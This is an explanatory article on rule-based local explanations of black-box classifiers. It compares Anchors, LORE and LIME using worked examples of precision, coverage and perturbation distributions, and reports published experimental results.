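# Anchors and rule-based local explanations of black-box classifiers

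## Explaining one prediction with an if-then rule

A rule-based local explanation is a short if-then statement that accounts for one output of a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank's software turns down a 22-year-old without a job who asked to borrow 10,000. The explanation might be "if the applicant is at most 25, has no job and asks for more than 5,000, then the software denies the loan." The rule covers this applicant and is meant to hold for nearly everyone else who meets its three conditions, whatever else is on their form. The two best-known methods for finding such rules, Anchors and LORE, both date from 2018.

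The model being explained is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "deny" or "grant". Most classifiers now learn f from examples, and the result may be a neural network or a vote among hundreds of decision trees, which nobody can follow by hand. An explanation method treats f as a black box when it only submits inputs and collects the predictions. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), who introduced LORE in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, apply the term both to models whose internals the observer cannot see and to models whose internals can be inspected but are too complex for humans to interpret. LORE requires only that its user can query the model as often as necessary. They expect this to be possible in a court case or when a company stress-tests its own product, but a rejected applicant who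 has only a letter from the bank cannot do it.

Explaining the whole of f is harder than explaining a single prediction f(x). A global explanation has to describe the classifier's behaviour on every possible input. If the classifier is complicated, any description short enough to read will be wrong for some inputs, usually without indicating which ones. A local explanation covers only f(x) and the predictions for inputs similar to x. Anchors and LORE both assume that a classifier that is very complicated overall still behaves simply near a given input, but this assumption fails for some inputs.

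Because these methods cannot inspect the internals of f, they can learn how it behaves near x only by altering part of x, submitting the altered input z, and comparing f(z) with f(x). For example, if a loan application is still rejected after a car is added to the applicant's assets, the car made no difference to that decision. A few such trials show little, because features act in combination, so the methods generate hundreds or thousands of altered inputs at random. The procedure for generating them defines a probability distribution, the perturbation distribution D, and a local explanation describes f only on inputs drawn from D.

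### Feature weights and the word "not"

Before rules, the usual product of this procedure was a list of weights. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, put forward, first redescribes x in terms a person can understand; for a text, that means recording which words are present. It then deletes random words to produce altered copies z, and queries f for the probability p(z) of the class it wants to explain. Each copy counts for more the closer it is to x, by a factor π(z) that falls off exponentially with the square of the distance. Finally LIME looks for the weights w, one per word, that minimise

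Σ π(z) · (p(z) − w·z′)²

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros that marks which words survive in z. To keep the answer readable, LIME allows only a fixed number of words to have a weight other than zero. The reader sees a short bar chart in which some words pull the prediction towards the class and others push it away.

Such charts can show that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one of its predictions, LIME put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Relying on such words is a strong reason not to deploy the classifier, and nobody could have detected the problem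 from the accuracy figure alone.

The same three researchers raised the objection that led to rules. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences such as sentences, to label reviews as positive or negative, and ran LIME on two of its predictions. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", which the network labelled positive. A reader who applies this weight to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to push that prediction towards positive as well.

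Deleting "not" from "This movie is not bad" leaves "This movie is bad", and a competent sentiment classifier switches from positive to negative. Near this sentence, the presence of "not" therefore raises the probability of a positive label. Near "This movie is not good" it lowers that probability, because deleting "not" leaves "This movie is good". A linear model has one weight per word and cannot make the effect of "not" depend on the word next to it, so even when it is fitted correctly, its weight for "not" has whichever sign holds near the sentence being explained.

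The reader does not know where the weight stops holding. Applying the weights only to similar sentences would still lead to mistakes, since "not bad" and "not good" differ by a single word. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that LIME can estimate how well its linear model fits the sampled copies and show the user that figure, but a single figure for the whole neighbourhood does not show where the neighbourhood ends.

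The rule for the same prediction is "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, predict positive." For the other sentence, it is "if 'not' and 'good' are both present, predict negative." A reader can quickly check whether either rule applies to a new sentence. A rule gives no prediction if either of its words is missing.

A rule about "not" and "bad" is clear, but it is of no use for the great majority of reviews, while LIME's weights offer at least a guess about any sentence that shares a word with the original. The rule also cannot show whether one of its words mattered more than the other. And a single example, chosen in the paper that introduced anchors to show a weakness of LIME, establishes only that the mistake is possible. Experiments with people are needed to measure how often they make it.

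### Predicates and rules

A rule is made of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on an input. For tabular data, a predicate typically restricts one column to a value or range, such as "job = none" or "age at most 25". For text, it is usually the presence of a word. A rule A is a conjunction of predicates that are all true of x, together with the class that f gave x. In the notation of the Anchors paper, A(z) = 1 means that z satisfies every predicate in A, so A(x) is always 1.

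The loan at the start of this section is an example from Guidotti and colleagues, who made it up to illustrate their definitions. The input and the rule are:

- x: age = 22, job = none, amount = 10,000, car = no
- A: age ≤ 25, job = none, amount > 5,000 → deny

Each predicate holds for x, as required. Two of them are looser than the applicant's actual values. For example, the applicant is 22, and the rule covers everyone up to 25. The rule omits the car, which implies that owning one would not have changed the outcome as long as the other three conditions still held. The text rule has the same form. Its x is "This movie is not bad", and A consists of the predicates "the word 'not' is present" and "the word 'bad' is present". Omitting "movie" implies that the label would stay the same if another noun replaced it.

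These predicates need not correspond to anything f computes. The LSTM in the sentiment example works on embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent words and sentences but that a reader can't interpret. The rule describes how the output depends on the words, but not how the LSTM computes that output.

A rule gives conditions that are sufficient for a prediction but not necessary. The loan rule, for example, is compatible with the bank refusing many 40-year-olds for other reasons. The rules that Anchors produces are sufficient only in a looser sense, because they allow exceptions. A rule counts as an anchor, in lower case, if f returns the same class as for x on a large enough share of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule. This share is the rule's precision, and the original experiments required it to be at least 95%. A rule that lists every feature of x in full detail can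 hardly be wrong, because it fits almost nothing but x, but the reader learns nothing from it. A good rule must therefore also have coverage, which means that it applies to a fair portion of the inputs.

### Where the methods come from

Researchers were turning trained models into rules long before either method existed. Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from neural networks in 1996, and work on extracting rules from whole models continues. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), for example, deals with models made of many decision trees, in which each path from root to leaf is already a rule. Most of this work aims to describe a model globally.

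Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) took the step to rules for single predictions in a short workshop paper, *Nothing Else Matters*. They proposed explaining a prediction by finding the part of the input that keeps it the same when everything else changes. They called the system aLIME, for anchor LIME. Their first example uses the "adult" dataset, a standard set of personal records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person whom the classifier predicted would not earn that much, the whole explanation was that they had no education beyond high school. The classifier was built from 400 trees, but it almost always predicts a low income for such people, whatever their age, occupation or working hours, so it is cruder than its construction suggests.

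The workshop paper looked for the shortest rule whose precision reaches a set level, building it greedily by adding at each step the predicate that raised precision most. In a simulation on the adult data and on hospital records, where the task was to predict whether and when a patient would return, the paper compared these rules with LIME's weights on a separate test set. Since LIME does not define where its weights apply, the paper applied each set of weights to all inputs within a chosen distance of x. The rules were more precise at every level of coverage. The paper acknowledged that the conditions were favourable, since the classifier behaved simply over large regions in both datasets, and two rules were enough to cover 65% of the input space for the adult data and 81% for the hospital data. The simulation involved no human participants, and a person's judgment of where LIME's weights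 apply might differ considerably from a distance threshold.

Some of the paper's other examples exposed obvious defects. A system that answers questions about pictures answered "banana" to a question about an image, and the rule for that answer was the single word "What". For the same image, the system gave that answer to about 95% of questions containing "What", including questions about what the ground or the bed was made of.

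The 2018 Anchors paper kept this idea but changed the objective to finding the rule with the largest coverage among those that are precise enough. The earlier version had used shortness as a stand-in for coverage. The paper also introduced a more efficient way to choose which candidate rules to query further. In the same year, Guidotti and his co-authors, a group in Pisa, introduced LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations). They presented it partly as an answer to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which they read as entitling people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. They restricted LORE to tabular data and decisions with two outcomes, while the Anchors paper also covered text and images.

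Anchors searches for a rule directly. It proposes candidate rules, draws altered inputs that satisfy each one, and checks with f how often the prediction stays the same. LORE instead creates a set of synthetic inputs around x, labels them with f, fits a small decision tree g to them, and reads the rule off the path that x follows through g. Because Anchors tests its rule against f itself, the precision it reports is an estimate of how f behaves under D. A LORE rule is true of the tree by construction, but it is true of f only as far as the tree matches f near x. The tree also has branches that end in the opposite class, and LORE obtains a second kind of rule from these with little extra computation. In the loan example, one of them is that an applicant over 25 who asks for no more than 5,000 gets the loan. Anchors does not provide this kind of rule to an applicant who was refused.

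### Rules beside feature weights today

Methods that assign a number to each feature remain more common than rule-based ones. The leading one besides LIME is SHAP, which uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide the difference between a prediction and a reference value among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, includes Anchors only as a boundary case. Anchors depends on a perturbation distribution, as LIME does, and researchers often use it as a baseline against attribution methods, but its output is a rule. One of the survey's main criteria for comparing methods, that the contributions sum to a total, therefore doesn't apply to it. Sarpong and Commey describe LIME, which fits a local linear model, and Anchors, which produces a local rule, as the two ends of one design space.

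Data on actual use are consistent with this, though the samples are small. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, which kinds of explanation method they had used in a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common, at 70.6%, while 26.5% had used counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the outcome. Rule explanations were not a separate category, so anyone who had used Anchors must have reported it under another one. *Explainable AI in healthcare* reviewed 36 studies, of which about 21 used SHAP and about 11 used LIME, and it mentions Anchors in a list of other methods.

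None of this is evidence that rules are worse explanations. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people why they had picked their method, 52.9% cited easy implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited its popularity, and 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it.

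## Precision and coverage

Anchors chooses a rule by its precision and coverage. Both are probabilities under the perturbation distribution D, so a reader can compute them by hand if the model is small enough.

The precision of a rule A is the probability that f gives an altered input z the same class as x, provided that z satisfies A:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1 ), with z drawn from D

Conditioning D on the rule A removes every input that violates the rule. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a paper on speeding up the algorithm, gives the restricted distribution explicitly. An input that satisfies A has its old probability divided by P(A(z) = 1), and every other input has probability zero. The result also depends on how a program draws such inputs for a table, a text or a picture.

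The coverage of A is the probability that a draw from D satisfies the rule in the first place:

cov(A) = P( A(z) = 1 ), with z drawn from D

Coverage depends only on the rule and on D, not on the classifier f, so a rule can have large coverage and still be wrong most of the time.

A rule A is an anchor for x if A(x) = 1 and prec(A) ≥ τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.95, which tolerates one exception in twenty. Outside toy examples nobody knows prec(A) exactly, because that would take the prediction of f on every possible input. The algorithm estimates it from a sample, and the sample can mislead. A further number, δ, limits that risk, and the full problem becomes:

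maximise cov(A) over all rules A that are true of x, subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ determines the largest share of exceptions a rule may have. Because the algorithm estimates that share from samples, it may accept a rule with more exceptions than τ allows, and δ limits the probability of this error. The two parameters are distinct, even though τ and 1 − δ were both 0.95 in the original experiments.

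### A loan model with eight possible applicants

Suppose a bank uses a classifier f that approves a loan if and only if the applicant has high savings, or has both high income and low debt. Let D be the distribution in which each of these three features independently takes either of its two values with probability one half, so that all eight possible applicants are equally likely. The applicant x has high income, low debt and low savings. The bank approves x and the four applicants with high savings, which makes five of the eight.

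Three predicates are true of x, and a rule may include or omit each of them, so there are eight possible rules. One of these is the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to everybody.

| Rule: approve if … | Applicants who satisfy it | Approved among them | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 8 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| high income | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| low debt | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
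| low savings | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| high income, low debt | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| high income, low savings | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| low debt, low savings | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| high income, low debt, low savings | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.125 |

With τ at 0.95, only two of these rules are anchors: "high income, low debt" and the rule that lists all three features. The shorter one has twice the coverage, so it solves the problem. It is also the part of the bank's policy that got x the loan. It omits savings because the bank approves any applicant with high income and low debt, whatever their savings.

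The best rule depends on τ. At τ = 0.75, "high income" is enough by itself, although it is wrong for one high earner in four, the one with high debt and low savings. "Low debt" does equally well, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. At τ = 0.6, the empty rule qualifies. Its coverage is 1, the maximum, so it would count as the best explanation even though it has no conditions that explain why x got the loan. Raising τ can only disqualify rules, so the largest available coverage never increases. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) reports the same trade-off on real data, where Anchors returned rules with lower average coverage when the required precision was higher.

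### What one more predicate does

Adding a predicate to a rule cannot increase its coverage. Every applicant with high income and low debt also has high income, so the longer rule applies to a subset of the inputs covered by the shorter one. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to reduce the work of searching for anchors. Once the search has found one anchor, it can discard any candidate with lower coverage than that anchor, since adding predicates to the candidate cannot raise its coverage.

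Unlike coverage, precision can rise or fall when a condition is added to a rule. In the loan model, the empty rule has precision 0.625, and adding "low savings", which is true of x, lowers it to 0.25. Yu and colleagues describe the search as a process in which coverage gradually falls while precision gradually rises. This is a reasonable description of a typical search, because the algorithm keeps the most precise candidates at each step.

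A little arithmetic explains the drop. Let a be the new predicate, let q be the share of inputs satisfying A that also satisfy a, and let r be the share of agreement with f(x) among the inputs that satisfy A but not a. Then

prec(A) = q · prec(A and a) + (1 − q) · r

The old precision is a weighted average of the new precision and r, so precision falls if the inputs that the new predicate excludes agree with f(x) more often than the inputs it keeps. "Low savings" excludes the four applicants with high savings. The bank approves all four, so r = 1 and the equation becomes 0.625 = 0.5 · 0.25 + 0.5 · 1.

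A predicate's effect on precision depends on the rule it is added to. Adding "low savings" to "high income" lowers precision from 0.75 to 0.5, but adding it to "high income, low debt" leaves precision at 1 and only halves the coverage. Because precision depends on the combination, we can't grade predicates separately and build the rule from the best ones. We have to search over combinations instead. There are 2ⁿ possible rules for n predicates, which is eight here but over a million for a sentence of twenty words.

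### Precise rules that explain little

The rule that lists all three features of x trivially has precision 1, because only x satisfies it. The same is true for any classifier and any input, so a rule that matches x exactly is always an anchor, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out. This guarantees that the optimisation problem has a solution and that the search ends, but the applicant learns only what was already on the application form. With three fair bits, such a rule covers one applicant in eight, but with twenty it would cover fewer than one in a million.

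The guarantee holds only for an exact match. For tables, Anchors usually uses ranges, such as an age above 28 and at most 37. A rule that includes x's range for every column also covers people whose values differ from x's within those ranges. If f classifies some of them differently from x, even the longest available rule can have exceptions.

At the other extreme, high precision is easy to achieve when f gives most inputs the same class. The precision of the empty rule is the base rate, meaning the share of inputs drawn from D that f puts in the class of x. If a fraud detector passes 97% of transactions as harmless, then "predict harmless" is an anchor at τ = 0.95 without any conditions, for every transaction the detector passes, and it has the maximum coverage of 1. Somebody who used this rule to predict the detector's output would seldom be wrong, but would learn nothing about what distinguishes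 a harmless transaction from a fraudulent one. For a transaction that the detector flags, the empty rule has precision 0.03, so an anchor's conditions have to raise precision from 0.03 to at least 0.95.

The adult dataset is less imbalanced. State and colleagues count 37,155 records with an income of at most $50,000 and 11,687 with a higher income. If a classifier predicts the two classes in these proportions and D resembles the data, the empty rule has a precision of about 0.76 for a low-income prediction and about 0.24 for a high-income one.

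In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) ran Anchors on one low-income and one high-income prediction, both from a boosted decision tree model. For a 19-year-old in sales with a low predicted income, the rule needed only two conditions, on education and marital status, and had precision 0.97 and coverage 0.37. For a 35-year-old professional with a high predicted income, the rule needed five conditions, on education, occupation, working hours, family relationship and age, and had precision 0.96 but coverage of only 0.01. The difference in coverage is in the direction expected from the arithmetic, but two records are not enough to prove that the base rate caused it, since the professional may also have been closer to the model's decision boundary.

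It therefore makes sense to compare a rule's precision with that of the empty rule. Going from 0.24 to 0.96 is a much larger improvement than going from 0.76 to 0.97. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided much of the problem in their published examples of rules for tabular data by training the classifiers on balanced versions of the datasets. Someone who has to explain an existing black box can't do this and must accept its base rate.

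### Rule length as a substitute

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues minimised rule length as a proxy for both coverage and the effort a reader needs to understand and apply a rule. Reducing that effort is a good reason to prefer short rules, whatever their coverage. But length is a reliable measure of coverage only in special cases.

In the loan model, each predicate holds independently for half of the applicants, so a rule with k predicates has coverage (1/2)ᵏ and the shortest anchor has the largest coverage. This is no longer true if D is changed so that high income and low debt each hold for 80% of applicants and high savings for only 10%, still independently. For an applicant x with all three advantages, "high savings" is then an anchor with one predicate, precision 1 and coverage 0.1, while "high income, low debt" is an anchor with two predicates, precision 1 and coverage 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64.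 Minimising length therefore selects the rule about savings, while maximising coverage selects the rule about income and debt.

The 2018 algorithm compares the anchors it finds by their coverage, but its default code for text minimises the number of words in the rule instead, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) report in *A Sea of Words*, a mathematical analysis of Anchors for text. They explain that coverage can take a lot of computation, and that the person who wants an explanation often has no collection of documents in which to count how frequently the words occur. The code therefore solves a slightly different problem from the one in the definition of an anchor. It will choose a rule with one rare word over a rule with two common ones, even if far more documents contain the common pair.

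### Coverage of what?

Lopardo and colleagues also define coverage differently from the 2018 formula, as the share of documents in a corpus that contain all the words of the rule. In their example, Anchors explains a positive prediction for a restaurant review with the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". The rule has precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12, so 12% of the reviews in the corpus contain all four words.

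Coverage would be different if measured under D. In the default code, each word of the review that isn't held fixed has a one-half probability of surviving. When no words are held fixed, the chance that these four words all survive is (1/2)⁴, or about 0.06. Any other four words that occur once in the review have the same chance, even if no other review contains them. Length and coverage are therefore equivalent under this D, so choosing the shortest rule sacrifices no coverage. The compromise is in using D, which consists of damaged copies of one review and contains no information about how other people write reviews.

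For tables, the two measures are closer. Ribeiro and colleagues take D from a validation dataset, a set of records kept out of training, so a rule's coverage under D is roughly the share of those records that satisfy it. For images, the two measures differ completely. An anchor is a set of patches of one photograph, and coverage under D is measured on versions of that photograph with another image pasted over the remaining patches. No other photograph contains the same patches, so every rule's coverage on a dataset of photographs would be close to zero.

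Coverage can also describe the reader of an explanation. In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues introduce the term as how often people think they can predict the model. In their later study with human participants, they measured this as the share of cases in which a participant gave any answer other than "I don't know", and called it perceived coverage. It can differ from the coverage of the rule. Someone who reads "if there is no education beyond high school, predict a low income" may conclude that the model predicts a high income for graduates. The rule doesn't apply to graduates, but this reader would confidently answer for them too, which would raise perceived coverage. Human precision concerns whether such answers are correct, and only experiments with people can determine it.

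Perceived coverage is the only kind of coverage that applies to both LIME and Anchors, because LIME produces a list of feature weights, which has no coverage in the formal sense. Comparing the two methods without human participants requires an assumption about when a reader of a LIME explanation would attempt a prediction.

### Simulated users

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME explanations on three tabular datasets: adult; rcdv, which records whether people released from prison were arrested again; and lending, which records whether loans from the website Lending Club went bad. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees, and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They then generated an anchor and a LIME explanation for each record in a validation set and applied every explanation to a separate test set. They simulated a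 user who, given an anchor, predicts the rule's class for test records that satisfy the rule and makes no prediction for the rest. They measured coverage as the share of test records for which the user makes a prediction, and precision as the share of those predictions that match the model's.

For LIME, the naive user applies the weights to every test record, however different it is from the one LIME explained. The other simulated user applies the weights and answers only if the resulting probability is above a threshold. The researchers chose that threshold separately for each dataset and model, so that average precision on the test set equalled that of the anchors. The results, in per cent, were these:

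| Dataset | Model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| adult | boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| adult | neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| rcdv | logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| rcdv | boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
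| rcdv | neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| lending | logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| lending | boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| lending | neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors had high precision on the test set, with averages between 93.4% and 99.7%. Two averages, both on rcdv, were slightly below the threshold of τ = 95%. The definition allows this because τ applies to precision under D, and the test set is a different collection of inputs. Naive use of LIME gave 65.7% to 81.0%.

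The gap in precision looks larger than it is, because the naive user answers for every record, including the difficult ones, while the user with an anchor answers for only 1.1% to 28.6% of them. A user who can skip most records should do better on the rest. The table also has no column for the empty rule, so readers cannot tell how much of either method's precision comes from the base rate. And few real users would apply a LIME chart to every record regardless of how similar it is to the one explained.

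The tuned threshold removes the mismatch by holding precision equal so that coverage can be compared. LIME then covers more in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model, and anchors cover more in four. The dataset matters more than the type of model. LIME covers about twice as much as anchors on all three adult models, and anchors cover more than twice as much as LIME on all three lending models. The printed anchors suggest why rules work well on the lending data. A credit score of at most 649 is enough alone for the boosted trees to predict a bad loan, while one of the rules for predicting a new arrest on rcdv needs five conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no clear winner. Their remark that LIME "is not able to outperform anchors" is true of the nine results as a whole but not of the adult data.

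Even this draw favours anchors, because the researchers set LIME's threshold by looking up what f predicts on the test records, which is exactly what an explanation should help a reader guess. They openly describe this use of an oracle, a source of otherwise unavailable answers, as "cheating". The thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models trained on the same dataset, so a reader could not learn one good value and reuse it. LIME therefore had a reliable indication of when to trust its weights in this comparison, which it does not normally provide.

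On the adult data, LIME's weights evidently contain enough information to predict f at 95% precision on twice as many records as an anchor covers, but a reader has no way of knowing where to stop applying them. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues also found that a threshold on distance, which they had used in the 2016 simulation, did strictly worse for LIME than a threshold on probability, so part of the earlier advantage of rules probably came from a poor choice of threshold for LIME.

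Low coverage for a single rule matters less to a reader who sees several. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore selected sets of explanations with a procedure they call submodular pick, which repeatedly adds the explanation that covers the most validation records not yet covered. For the boosted trees on rcdv, an average anchor covers 4.8% of the test records, and ten anchors selected this way covered about 50%. Ten average anchors would reach 48% only if none of them overlapped. When sets were selected this way, anchors covered more than LIME at the same precision on adult and rcdv, the two datasets for which the paper plots the results. Neither method was clearly ahead when explanations were picked at random.

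## What the rule is tested on

A claim that a rule is 95% precise is incomplete without the distribution D from which the altered inputs are drawn. Suppose a bank's classifier f approves a home-improvement loan exactly when the applicant has a mortgage (a = 1) and home insurance (b = 1). Mortgage lenders usually require insurance, so 98% of the bank's past applicants with a mortgage also have insurance. For an applicant with both, consider the rule "if a = 1, then approve". If D resembles the past applicants, b equals 1 in 98% of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule, and the precision is 0.98. If D sets b by a fair coin toss, the precision is 0.5. At τ = 0.95, the rule is an anchor under the first distribution but not under the second, where the only anchor is the rule with both conditions.

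Both figures are correct. The 0.98 is how often somebody using the rule would correctly predict f's decisions on the bank's usual applicants. The 0.5 shows that f depends on b. An applicant who learns that a mortgage is enough might cancel the insurance, and f would then refuse the loan. But the coin also produces many applicants with a mortgage and no insurance, and the bank has seen very few of these. If f learned from past applicants, it had few such examples to learn from, and its predictions for these people may be erratic. The same choice affects LORE, which generates its neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm.

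### Rows assembled from other rows

To test a rule on tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the values in its predicates and copy the rest of the row from one record in the validation dataset. The copied values, such as occupation, education and working hours, fit together because they come from one real person, but they may not fit the values that the rule fixes. On the adult data, for example, if a rule has the condition "relationship = husband", the rest of the row may come from a woman's record, so the input to f lists the same person as female and a husband.

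The paper does not specify whether the rest of the row must come from a record that satisfies the rule. In Alibi, Seldon's open-source library that includes Anchors, it can come from any record. *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* picks training rows at random, then overwrites only the rule's columns with values from rows that satisfy the rule.

This can change the precision a great deal. Suppose 20% of the bank's applicants have a mortgage, and only 10% of the others have home insurance. The share of all applicants with insurance is then

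0.2 · 0.98 + 0.8 · 0.10 = 0.276

Alibi's sampler takes every value from a real record, but it sets a to 1 in every row and leaves b unchanged, so it estimates a precision of about 0.28 for the mortgage rule. Conditioning the data on the rule would keep only the rows where a = 1 and give a precision of 0.98. The two calculations agree if the free columns are independent of the columns in the rule. Alibi would report a coverage of 0.2, measured on the real training rows, alongside a precision of 0.28, measured on the sampled rows.

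In this case the sampler underestimates the rule's precision, but it can also greatly overestimate it. Suppose a different f refuses everyone with a = 1 and b = 1 and approves everyone else. Let a equal 1 for only 1% of people, and let b equal 1 for 98% of those people and 2% of the rest, which is about 3% of people overall. For an unusual applicant with a = 1 and b = 0, the rule "if a = 1, then approve" has a precision of 0.97 on assembled rows and passes as an anchor. Among real people with a = 1, it is right 2% of the time.

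Such extreme dependence between columns is probably rare, because Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors stayed precise on held-out records of real people. Someone with a new table can run the same check by counting how often f's prediction matches the rule's on real records that satisfy the rule.

### Similar words or UNK

For text, the 2018 paper and the program its first author released construct D differently. The paper's method replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, and words with a similar meaning are more likely to be chosen. The altered sentences are coherent and as long as the original. For example, "This movie is not bad" might become "This film is not bad".

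Lopardo and colleagues, who studied the code as of February 2023, report that the official release does not implement this method. By default, the program replaces each word outside the rule, with probability one half, by UNK, a token for an unknown word. Alternatively, BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences, can choose the replacements. Alibi offers UNK, similar words and language models, and Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module* gives UNK with probability one half as the default. Alibi's option for similar words follows the distribution of the 2018 paper only if users also turn on weighting by similarity, which is off by default.

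With UNK, f classifies badly damaged sentences. If a rule keeps two words of a 20-word review, UNK replaces, on average, nine of the other 18 in each copy. For a classifier that only counts words from a fixed vocabulary, this amounts to deleting them, since UNK is not in the vocabulary. Lopardo and colleagues worked out mathematically which words Anchors chooses for such classifiers. A neural network that reads the whole sentence also processes the UNKs. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting nonsense can fool a classifier.

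The choice of D can also change the length of the rule. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* explains a negative label for a review that calls a film visually flashy but narratively opaque. With similar words instead of UNK as replacements, the rule needed more words to guarantee the negative label, according to an older version of the Alibi page. One likely reason is that UNK only removes evidence, while a real word can add evidence for the opposite class. For example, replacing UNK with "dull" in "This is a UNK book" adds evidence for a negative label.

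Real words are a harder test than a meaningless wildcard on some datasets and an easier one on others. In *Improving Anchor-based Explanations*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2020) compared inserting a wildcard with inserting random words of the same part of speech. They used movie reviews and tweets, and the task for the tweets was to predict which of 20 emojis the writer had used. They scored each rule by F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and its coverage, after dividing the coverage by the share of altered inputs that the classifier puts in the same class as the original text. Across four types of classifier, rules for the reviews scored 0.98 to 1.00 with the wildcard and 0.35 to 0.52 with real words. Rules for the tweets scored 0.27 to 0.44 with the wildcard and 0.56 to 0.85 with real words. Delaunay and colleagues attribute the wildcard's low scores to the classifier having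 to decide from fewer words.

An ordinary text rule can only require words to be present, but a prediction may also depend on a word being absent, so Delaunay and colleagues also let rules require absence. Nearly every word in the language is absent from any given sentence, so they considered only 20 words, chosen from those that often occur beside the words of x. For "This is a good book", candidates might include "very" and "scientific". The altered inputs keep the whole sentence and add some of these words. For one tweet about getting caught in a downpour, the rule required "downpour" to be present and "caring" to be absent.

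Rules about absent words had the highest F1 on the tweets for all four classifiers, between 0.82 and 0.95. On the reviews they scored between 0.79 and 0.98, below the wildcard each time. They were often long, averaging seven to nine conditions on the tweets for three of the classifiers. These results come from only ten texts per dataset. The scores are also hard to compare, because precision and coverage are measured on the altered inputs that each method generates. Adding a few words to an intact tweet may change its label less often than erasing half of it, so the high scores may partly reflect an easier test.

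### A beagle under water

An image rule consists of superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Ribeiro and colleagues laid other pictures over the superpixels outside the rule to explain why Inception-V3, a neural network for recognising objects, had labelled a photograph "beagle". The anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still labelled some altered images "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when these parts appeared under water, in the sky or attached to a human body.

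Ribeiro and colleagues call this D "quite unrealistic" and the images "admittedly bizarre", but they reasonably conclude from them that legs and a plausible setting affect the network's prediction less than they would a person's. Ordinary photographs could hardly have shown this, since nearly all beagles in them have legs and stand on the ground. But the anchor's precision is a success rate on collages, so it does not indicate how often the network will recognise beagles in new photographs. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to classify collages sensibly, either.

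Unless the user supplies background pictures, Alibi uses a milder alteration, which according to the library's documentation fills each masked patch with the patch's average colour. A patch of evenly blue sky looks almost the same afterwards, so if f relies on blue sky to recognise an aeroplane, this test may not detect it, and the rule can omit the sky. Laying a picture of a forest over the same patch would be more likely to reveal the dependence.

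### Cut points chosen before the search

Before building rules, Anchors divides each continuous column into bins. The rules can use only the edges of those bins, so Anchors does not search for the best age limit when it builds a rule about age. By default, Alibi places the edges at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data, as Seldon documents. Each edge yields one predicate, such as "age at most 28" or "age above 28", whichever is true of x. Two such predicates together make a range.

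If the bin edges are in the wrong place, there may be no anchor. Suppose f predicts a low income for everyone aged 25 or under and a high income for everyone else, and the lowest edge is 28. For a 22-year-old, the narrowest available condition is "age at most 28". If the ages from 17 to 28 are equally common, f predicts a low income for nine of these twelve ages, so the precision is 0.75. Adding conditions on the other columns does not raise the precision if age is independent of them. The rule "age at most 25" would have a precision of 1, but the search cannot form it. According to Alibi's documentation, binning can make the precision threshold unreachable, and the program then returns a rule that falls short of it. Users therefore need to check the reported precision before they treat the result as an anchor.

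More edges are not necessarily better. Delaunay and colleagues compared five ways of binning on three synthetic datasets and two real ones. The original program already offered quartiles, deciles and a method that chooses edges so that f's predictions within each bin are as uniform as possible. They added k-means clustering, which groups nearby values without using f, and MDLP, Fayyad and Irani's method based on the minimum description length principle. MDLP also places edges where the predicted class changes, but it is designed to use as few bins as possible.

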